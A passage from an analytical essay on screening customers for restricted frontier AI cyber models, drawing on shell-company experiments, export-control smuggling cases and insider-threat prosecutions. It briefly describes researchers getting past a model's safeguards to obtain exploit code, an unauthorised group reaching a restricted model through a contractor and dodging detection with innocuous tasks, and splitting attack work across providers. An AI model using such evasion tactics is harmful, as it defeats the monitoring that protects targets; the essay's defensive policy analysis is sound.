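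The agents' judgement of risk was worse than their overall record. *Global Shell Games*, a report on the experiment, describes customer profiles that resembled money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers. Agents largely treated risky customers like safe ones. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, found that offering to pay a premium made agents less likely to follow the rules, while mentioning international law had no significant effect. The finding about premiums should worry AI developers, because they also earn money from the customers they vet.

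Location was a poor guide too. A customer had to approach more than 25 agents in offshore financial centres to get an anonymous company, but only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. Most American agents never answered, but over 40% of those who did required no identification. A reviewer who trusts a Delaware company more than a Cayman Islands one may therefore be trusting the riskier of the two.

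Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their laws. It took an average of 10 approaches instead of 11. That difference may mean nothing because the pool of agents had changed, but there was no sign of improvement. The researchers counted offers, not completed sales, and some agents might have asked for a passport later. An agent who sells a company for a few hundred dollars also has much less to lose than Anthropic would from selling model access to an attacker.

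Sellers of radioactive material are a closer comparison, because the danger is obvious and a regulator vets the buyers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested the licensing system three times. It reported the first test in 2007, after a Senate subcommittee asked it to check whether reforms prompted by an earlier critical report had worked. PBS News Hour (2007) reported that undercover agents posed as West Virginia businessmen with a company that existed only on paper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posted them a licence within four weeks. According to World Nuclear News, its staff hadn't searched for the company online or in state registers. Maryland, which does its own licensing, stopped the investigators by telling them that inspectors would have to visit their premises.

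For its next test, reported in 2016, GAO set up three fictitious companies and leased space for each. It left the premises empty so that any competent inspector who visited would refuse the application, according to ASIS International. Regulators refused two of the applications but approved the third after an official accepted GAO's assurances "without scrutinizing key aspects of the fictitious business", as Exchange Monitor quotes the report. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, confirmed that GAO then altered the licence and placed orders with two companies, which could have given it double the authorised quantity. GAO judged that enough for a more dangerous category of material, suitable for a "dirty bomb" that spreads radiation with ordinary explosives. Three attempts are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a site visit helps only if the inspector is willing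 to disbelieve the applicant.

In a third investigation, GAO bypassed the licensing office by forging licences. It bought radioactive material from two American sellers through shell companies, including five it had set up from 2020 with their own websites, according to the NRC. The sellers had to obtain a copy of the customer's licence but didn't have to verify it with the regulator, according to World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud*. AI developers are in a better position because the company that approves a customer also controls the account and switches on the model, leaving no paper licence to alter. An applicant could still forge the certificates and references it submits for approval, which is why Anthropic is right to want evidence it can check with the issuer.

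Many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers as well as the sequences they order, but dangerous orders can still get through. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described one test to a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024). With the FBI's approval, his team placed orders with 38 firms for fragments of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people. Thirty-six of the firms shipped DNA, and together the fragments were enough to generate the virus. The team had disguised the orders only lightly, according to UNMC.

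Each supplier could see only its own part of the order. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign similarly split its intrusions into innocent-looking jobs, and a customer approved by several AI developers could split the work between them. The developers would have to compare records to notice. Esvelt's result is better evidence about how firms screen orders than about how they screen customers, and a better experiment would separate the two. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* set out a plan to do so in 2024 and 2025, varying both the customers' attributes and the sequences' level of risk. An AI developer could copy that design by sending the same suspicious requests from a plausible company and an implausible one.

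### The training company with no students

Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud providers without paying, and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, he opened numerous accounts under various names and company affiliations. Some used email addresses from two companies he operated, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC.

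Parks then persuaded the providers to give him heightened privileges, including more computing than they would normally allow. He falsely told one of them that he was building a global online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once. He deflected the providers' questions about his questionable data usage and unpaid bills. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024 and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison in August 2025.

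Asking a cloud provider for heightened privileges is similar to asking an AI developer for a higher tier of model access. Parks got those privileges by using companies he really operated and making up a purpose. The providers had good reason to be careful because they were losing their own money. They became suspicious because of his usage and unpaid bills, which they could see only after letting him in. Someone who wanted a frontier model for an attack could pay on time, which would give the developer less reason for suspicion. However, cloud providers in 2021 sold computing to almost anyone, while an applicant for Anthropic's Red Team tier today would need better evidence than a company email address and a business plan.

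### From fifty partners to ten thousand applicants

A developer can avoid most of these problems by inviting customers instead of waiting for them to apply. Anthropic could tell that Microsoft and JPMorganChase were real companies without checking their registration numbers, and an impostor trying to join Project Glasswing at its launch would have had to pose as an organisation whose staff Anthropic could easily contact. Suppose the developer in the example ignored the 10,000 applications and invited 50 organisations it knew to be honest. It would admit no dangerous customers, which is better than any realistic screening could achieve, but it would exclude 9,850 honest organisations, compared with 495 under the imperfect check.

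This is a good argument for a short list when the aim is to gain a few months for the most important defenders. It does not show that the same developer could safely approve thousands of organisations, because the short list is safe only because the developer already knows each member, and it does not already know thousands.

As access expands, outsiders also know less about who has it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations that joined Glasswing in June. Few people can therefore judge whether these organisations deserve trust, although anyone could judge the launch partners. By November, Anthropic was also taking applications from life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

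Careful review also takes more staff time as the number of customers grows, but a large AI company could afford it. If a thorough review takes 20 hours, reviewing 50 organisations would take 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person. Reviewing 10,000 would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. Anthropic's reviews for the Red Team tier are already taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand, but it could hire more reviewers. Extra hours help less when there is little information to find. A reviewer could spend a month investigating a three-person testing firm registered 14 months ago and still not know who funds it.

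OpenAI has chosen to rely on rules. When it expanded its programme in April, it argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) for "clear, objective criteria" and for automating the decisions over time. Clear rules are fairer to unknown applicants than personal connections are, but a dishonest applicant can learn from them exactly what to prepare. OpenAI keeps some of the checks secret, which makes preparation harder, but then honest applicants can't learn why they failed.

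OpenAI has already had one failure of this kind. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked those users to apply again. It hasn't said how many accounts were affected or whether anyone dangerous had gained access. One of these users said in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that they had access for more than a month before losing it. According to the post, the new check found them ineligible, and support staff could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's policy that support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Unless the rules or the user's circumstances had changed, one of the two decisions must have been wrong.

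A provider can serve more organisations without vetting them all to the same standard. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to run managed services, in which their own staff operate Claude and clients receive only the finished work. Fifty well-known firms could serve thousands of clients this way, and Anthropic would need to know only those fifty well. Somebody would still have to check that each client owned the systems it wanted tested, because a report on the flaws in a rival's network is useful to an attacker even if a reputable firm wrote it.

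## What does export-control compliance show about approved buyers?

American export controls on AI chips are the largest real-world test of selling only to approved buyers. Since October 2022, companies have needed a government licence to send the most advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 they could ship them to a Singaporean company without one. The seller had to judge whether that company was what it appeared to be, much as Anthropic has to judge an applicant for Mythos. Hundreds of thousands of chips have probably reached China anyway. Most of the chips that prosecutors and journalists have described went through companies the sellers had accepted as customers.

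### What sellers have to check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets an export licence. Its policy changes often. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China.

When a sale needs no licence, the seller does most of the checking. It asks the buyer who will use the goods and where. It compares the names with restricted-party lists, chiefly the Entity List, which names organisations that sellers need a licence to supply, wherever those organisations are. It should also watch for warning signs, such as a buyer with no obvious use for what it has ordered, and hold the shipment until it has an explanation.

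American officials wrote a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, to stop listed companies from trading through subsidiaries with other names. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) then suspended the rule for a year. The suspension ended on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it.

Officials can also visit a buyer to see whether the goods are still there, but these end-use checks require the host government's cooperation. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the US may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent the checks.

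In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas identifies 11 tactics that smugglers can use between the first purchase and the final shipment through a third country. He argues that officials underestimate smuggling partly because they overlook how much harder it is to stop when smugglers combine several tactics. He proposes that the government certify chip distributors and make quick spot checks when a shipment is late.

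### How many chips got through

In October 2023, a year after the controls began, the think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter China that year. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand entered in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

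Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. By the end of 2025, its median estimate is that smuggled chips had the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After discounting allegations that might be false and scaling up for undetected smuggling, it got a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by how much each might sell, and got about 700,000. It is encouraging that the two estimates are close, but the methods use some of the same cases, and the seller count relies heavily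 on CNAS's earlier assumptions.

The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch allows for a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Counts of banned AI accounts similarly don't show how much misuse goes undetected.

### Two buyers that passed the checks

Two cases account for about 252,000 (89%) of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's table of alleged diversions. In both, the buyer was a company in Southeast Asia that could order openly. Large cases are easier for prosecutors and journalists to find, so the true share from such cases is probably lower. Still, a seller that worries mainly about suspicious strangers would be focusing on the wrong buyers.

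The larger case involves servers made by Supermicro, a Silicon Valley company. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed Southeast Asian company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and used false documents to pose as their end user. It then had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent many of them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

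Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder and senior vice president for business development, directed the scheme with two others. The indictment names neither Supermicro nor its chief executive as a defendant (Fortune, 2026). If the charges are true, one of Supermicro's own leaders helped a customer deceive the compliance team that was trying to vet it. AI developers also employ salespeople to win large contracts, so the staff who approve customers should not report to the staff who sell to them.

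When the company's auditors visited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly filled it with dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines already in China. Before a separate Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and stick them on the dummies. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, while Liaw pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). BIS put shipments to the buyer on hold only after billions of dollars' worth of orders.

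The other big buyer was Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean entity. Three weeks before that transfer, the US had barred unlicensed sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers or data-centre experience at the time, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, sets out these warning signs, drawing partly on reporting by the New York Times. They could all have been found without intelligence work, and a reviewer who asked when and why the owner had changed would have had good reason to stop the sale.

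Epoch cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inspectors found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. He also said that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and that Nvidia hadn't found proof of smuggling by Megaspeed (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). The Justice Department is also investigating.

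Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he didn't give a number. McGuire considers this the most important unanswered question. Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. Huang argued that he couldn't answer for those customers' sales. This fairly describes how the trade works, and it is why vetting only the first buyer doesn't achieve much.

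### Smaller fronts

The other prosecutions show how little a front company needs to look like a plausible user of AI chips.

| Case | Alleged or admitted scale | Company or cover | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million diverted in one short period | Southeast Asian company posing as end user | One guilty plea; Liaw's trial due in March 2027 |
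| California server exports | More than $300 million | Owner's technology company | Arrest on October 1, 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Houston company, straw buyers and false labels | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others charged |
| Janford Realtor | 400 chips | Tampa property company | Case unsealed in November 2025 |

In Operation Gatekeeper, conspirators bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries who claimed that the goods were for American customers or countries that needed no licence. Workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* also reports that investigators seized more than $50 million worth of processors, so the controls stopped some of the trade.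 The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports the arrest of a technology company's owner in the San Gabriel Valley.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common route in which a front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a user who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirects the shipment. The $974 million total is close to the sum we get for the four cases if we count only $510 million for the Supermicro case, so it probably leaves out the rest of that buyer's orders.

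Selling only to companies inside the US wouldn't solve the problem. McGuire points out that American rules don't prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms in the US. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some of these firms had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

### Renting the chips instead

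A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre instead of smuggling them. Renting was generally legal when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, so Epoch left rented chips out. At the Huang hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

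The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to GPUs on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, counted across linked data centres. Data centres that were already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

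The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned users. BIS had concluded, in effect, that it couldn't rely on sellers to tell good buyers from bad ones in these countries. Singapore is still studying the effects, and Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom.

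The threshold suits a rule about training powerful models, because training them takes many chips for months. It would not affect a criminal who rented eight chips under a false name to run an open-weight model.

Another proposal, made by the Commerce Department in January 2024, would have come closer to addressing that problem. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. The department hadn't finalized it when the Biden administration left office a year later, and its status since then is unclear. The November 2026 changes that Morrison Foerster lists don't include this requirement.

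BIS has imposed a narrower customer-checking requirement through chip licences. Under its January 2026 policy, a buyer of certain licensed chips in China must use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the Federal Register. This again leaves a private company to vet the next user, and this time the company is in the country the controls target.

### The June 2026 limits on models

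In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig described as the first known use of its kind. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic.

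Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It could identify the organisation that held an account, but not the citizenship of each person using it. Better customer vetting wouldn't necessarily fix this. Anthropic now accepts driving licences from individual applicants, but a driving licence doesn't prove nationality.

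The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. Because the substitutes worked equally well, s − t in the earlier formula was close to zero for this technique.

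Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. But O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk beyond those other public models pose. The government may have feared that someone would find a broader bypass. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders can't judge the government's reasons.

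On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of approved American organisations. Fable 5, the more heavily filtered version, stayed offline. For a few days, those organisations had the more dangerous model and the public had neither, so access was strictly enterprise-only.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, initially to only about 20 customers. O'Brien reported that the administration had to approve them. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying that it had started with trusted partners at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. It also said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing the companies with "No law. No process. No oversight."

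The limits ended in stages:

- **June 30:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless coding requests. Mythos 5 stayed with a narrow group of American organisations for the time being.
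- **July 9:** OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to the public after the administration approved it. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated the model, and that the commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director took part in the approval process.

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of this reduced misuse. That would have been difficult because Fable had been on sale for only three days before the directive, too short a time to establish a normal rate of abuse. The suspension then lasted less than three weeks, during which attackers could use every other model on the market. The clearest security gain was the new filter, which Anthropic could have built without cutting anyone off, though perhaps not as quickly.

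The government has since moved away from a general rule on exporting models. Its November 2026 chip rule formally withdrew most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting certain models' parameters.

### How far the comparison holds

A hosted model is much easier to control than a chip. After a server ships, its seller has to send someone to check on it, and that person may find a replica. A developer can usually see what an approved customer asks its model to do, so a dishonest customer has to deceive the developer with every request, whereas the chip smugglers only had to deceive inspectors during a visit. The developer can also cut the customer off, while Nvidia could not shut off the chips that Megaspeed already owned. A banned customer might still come back through a relay, but it would need a new source of access each time it was caught, while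 a smuggled chip keeps working for years.

In other ways, chips are easier to control than logins. They are heavy and expensive, and smugglers have to box, relabel and ship them through ports. Someone can send a login abroad in a second without creating a customs record.

Chip controls can succeed even when many chips are smuggled, because they aim to limit a country's total computing power. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, China had about 9% of the world total, and would have had about 6% without smuggling. Nobody knows what its share would have been without the controls, and China itself restricted imports of one Nvidia chip that it could legally buy. But a country that gets a tenth of the chips it wants has to train smaller models or take longer. By contrast, even if vetting keeps out nine-tenths of would-be attackers, each of the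 others gets the whole model. The speed of the 2025 espionage campaign suggests that some may need it for only a few hours. Usage limits would help, but they would have to be tight enough to inconvenience honest security teams.

The controls have clearly raised costs. Epoch found that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, goods worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. Such a markup matters to a company that wants thousands of chips, but it would matter much less to an intelligence service buying a month of model access, because even ten times the normal price would be small next to its users' salaries. Petty criminals are more likely to give up, particularly when a public model is nearly as good.

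Controls also seem to have delayed large-scale smuggling, though it's hard to say by how much. CNAS estimated that hundreds or low thousands of chips were smuggled in 2023, while Epoch's median estimate was 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. Smuggling was low in 2023 partly because the rules were weaker. Commerce tightened them in October of that year, which gave buyers more reason to evade them. The same thing happened when the US restricted another chip, the H20, from April to July 2025. Smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips in those months, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch, and grey-market demand appeared to fall when the restriction ended.

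If model access follows this pattern, attempts to divert it will increase as the gap between restricted and public models widens. A filtered public version may reduce the pressure by giving most people something good enough. The pattern would also make a clean record in the first months of a restriction weak evidence about later months. A year into the chip controls, the best available guess was still that smuggling was small. By December 2026, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models for eight months.

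## What if the misuser works for an approved customer?

A developer approves an organisation, but employees, contractors and programs use the model. Even if the developer correctly checks the organisation's owners and purpose, it learns little about the individual people using the model. The Supermicro prosecution involved an alleged insider on the seller's side, but an honest buyer can also employ someone who misuses its access.

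Some of a customer's requests are sent automatically. A bank might connect a model to the system that tests its code every night, using one API key for the whole job. The model's developer sees the bank's key on each request, but not which programmer set up or changed the job. An employee could hide a few of their own requests among the job's.

### A few misusers among ten thousand people

Suppose a developer approves 200 honest organisations, each gives 50 people access, and one person in 2,000 is willing to misuse the model. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a real rate. The developer should expect five misusers among the 10,000 users, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or over 99%.

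The risk is much smaller for any one company. A company with 50 users has a 2.5% chance of employing a misuser, so about 195 of the 200 companies could correctly vouch for all their users, but the developer doesn't know which ones.

| Organisations | Users in each | Expected misusers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 50 | 50 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 200 | 50 | 5 | 99% |
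| 200 | 25 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.5 | 39% |

The first three rows roughly follow the growth of Project Glasswing, from its launch partners in April to about 200 organisations in June. Limiting each of the 200 organisations to five users reduces the risk more than cutting the list to 50 organisations, without excluding any. Anthropic's limit of 25 users at its highest tier helps, but in this example it would still leave a 92% chance of at least one misuser.

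The calculation assumes that misusers appear independently. If they came in groups of five, perhaps because one had recruited the others, the expected number of misusers would still be five, but the chance of having at least one would fall to 63%. A group could also do more damage than five strangers, because its members could approve each other's work.

How much harm five misusers would do depends on who they are. Using the figures from the earlier worked example, the model would add about $5,000 of expected harm if they were like the petty criminals and $25 million if they were like the state teams. A professional security tester with a grudge or a debt probably falls somewhere between these groups.

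### The April 2026 Mythos incident

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a few people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

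The members used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to hunt for information about unreleased AI models. They ran bots that searched unsecured websites for details developers had left there. One member also had permission to use Anthropic models and related software through contract work evaluating them, according to a long extract from Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group combined this access with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to work out where the new model was. They had tried several other approaches first, according to VKTR.

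If Bloomberg's source is right, a person with permission to use some models reached another they weren't allowed to use. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". The breach took no new attack on the AI itself. Companies have had trouble for years with contractors who have more access than their jobs require, and the fix is well known.

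The contractor apparently worked for one of Anthropic's suppliers, not for a Glasswing member, so stricter vetting of members would not have prevented the incident. Developers use outside companies to test and evaluate models, often before any customer has access. A count of approved customers therefore understates how many people could reach a restricted model.

Anthropic confirmed little. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or spread beyond that environment. The wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the access from reporters and not from its own monitoring. The claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models comes only from Bloomberg's source.

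According to that source, the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. The source said the group had tried to avoid detection by giving Mythos no cybersecurity tasks and building things like simple websites instead. The source had good reason to make the group sound harmless, but the account is consistent with Anthropic's later finding that it had seen no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models up to August. The choice of tasks is still worrying, because a filter for attack requests won't flag an unauthorised person building a website. A developer therefore has to monitor who is using the model as well as what they ask for.

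The access lasted at least two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* on April 23 that the group still had access. CISA, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, did not have the model at that point, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic was still investigating on April 22. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its findings since, so outsiders can't tell when the access ended, whether anyone else used the same route, or what happened to the contractor.

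David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies had probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. I think this reasoning, which is the same as in the invented example, is correct. With 4,000 users and the same rate, the chance of at least one misuser is 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but that doesn't follow, because the Discord group had a lucky connection that an intelligence service may not have had. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter told the news outlet Semafor in June that suspicions of access to Mythos 5 by a China-linked group were part of the reason for the government's export limits. The suspicion was unconfirmed, and without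 a known route it isn't evidence about insiders.

### Criminals in trusted security jobs

The Discord group seems to have been more curious than malicious. But American court cases show that people in trusted security jobs sometimes commit serious crimes.

In December 2025, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin pleaded guilty in Florida to conspiring to extort American companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Goldberg had managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, helping companies recover from attacks. Martin had worked at another firm, DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims. According to the Department of Justice, they and a third man in the industry attacked several companies in 2023 using ransomware called ALPHV BlackCat, and agreed to give the ransomware's administrators a fifth of any ransom. One victim paid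 about $1.2 million in Bitcoin.

The men got their ransomware from a criminal service, and the charges did not depend on misuse of their employers' tools. The case is therefore evidence that people in their position may be willing to commit such crimes, but it does not show whether access through an employer would help them. Goldberg and Martin are the sort of people an approved security firm would nominate as users of a restricted cyber model, and their experience would have helped them pass a credential check.

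Peter Williams abused his employer's access while he was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits (tools that take advantage of software flaws) for the US government and selected allies. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker that openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. The Department of Justice put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

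Trenchant closely resembles an organisation with access to a restricted cyber model. It had a small staff, secure networks, government customers and a product that everyone knew was dangerous. Williams had wide access to those networks because he was senior. When the company learned of a leak, it put him in charge of the investigation, according to court documents.

Williams also stole finished exploits, not the means of making them. An employee of an approved customer could likewise steal what a model produces. Even employees of Anthropic's Enterprise customers, who can't instruct Mythos directly, get a list of flaws in the code they scan. If the code is a widely used library and nobody has fixed the flaws yet, the list from a single legitimate scan would be worth money to someone like Williams's buyer.

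### Employees under false names

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad, mainly to earn money for the government. They apply under stolen or borrowed identities, and helpers in the United States often keep the workers' laptops in "laptop farms" so that they appear to be in the country. Christina Chapman, who ran one from her home in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The Department of Justice linked her scheme to jobs at 309 American businesses, including Fortune 500 companies, and to more than $17 million in revenue.

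Most of these workers seem to want only a salary, but some also take data. In June 2025 the Department of Justice described a scheme in which an overseas conspirator accessed export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that was developing AI-powered equipment. A worker with that kind of access could also use the employer's restricted model.

Ordinary hiring checks don't reliably stop a misuser from getting a job at an approved customer. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to recognise security threats, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant had four video interviews and passed a background check by using a real American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new hire's laptop started loading malware. It cut off the laptop within about half an hour and reported no loss of data.

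Big companies catch many of these applicants. Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, said in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024. That is reassuring about Amazon's recruiters, but with so many attempts, they have to be right very often. An AI developer that approves a customer relies on that customer's hiring process, which it has probably never inspected.

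### What a company can do

The standard defences against insiders long predate frontier AI. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) recommends several of them in response to the April incident, including tighter permissions, expiring access, detailed logs and regular audits of who can use what. They would have helped to different degrees in the cases above.

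Each person should have their own login, because when five people share one, their activity looks like one person's. Named accounts make misuse traceable, which may deter people who know this, but they don't prevent it. Programs also need a separate key for each job, with an employee responsible for it. Otherwise a dishonest employee can avoid their named account by using a program's key, and an outsider who steals that key will be harder to spot.

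**Least privilege** means giving people only the access their work requires, for only as long as they need it. It is probably the control that would have stopped the Discord group. A contractor hired to evaluate one model should get an error message when they try to use another, even if they know where it is. The developer has to enforce this on its own machines because it can't count on every vendor to do so. Least privilege is less useful against someone whose job requires the dangerous ability, such as someone on a bank's security team who is authorised to attack the bank's systems.

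**Separation of duties** means that no single person can complete a sensitive task alone. For example, one tester might submit a network owner's permission to attack it, and a colleague would have to approve the target before the model accepted it. The person who manages accounts shouldn't also review their activity, and a manager with access to secrets shouldn't investigate a leak of them, as one did at Trenchant. But the control slows every honest job, and it fails if the people involved work together, as the three members of the ransomware conspiracy did.

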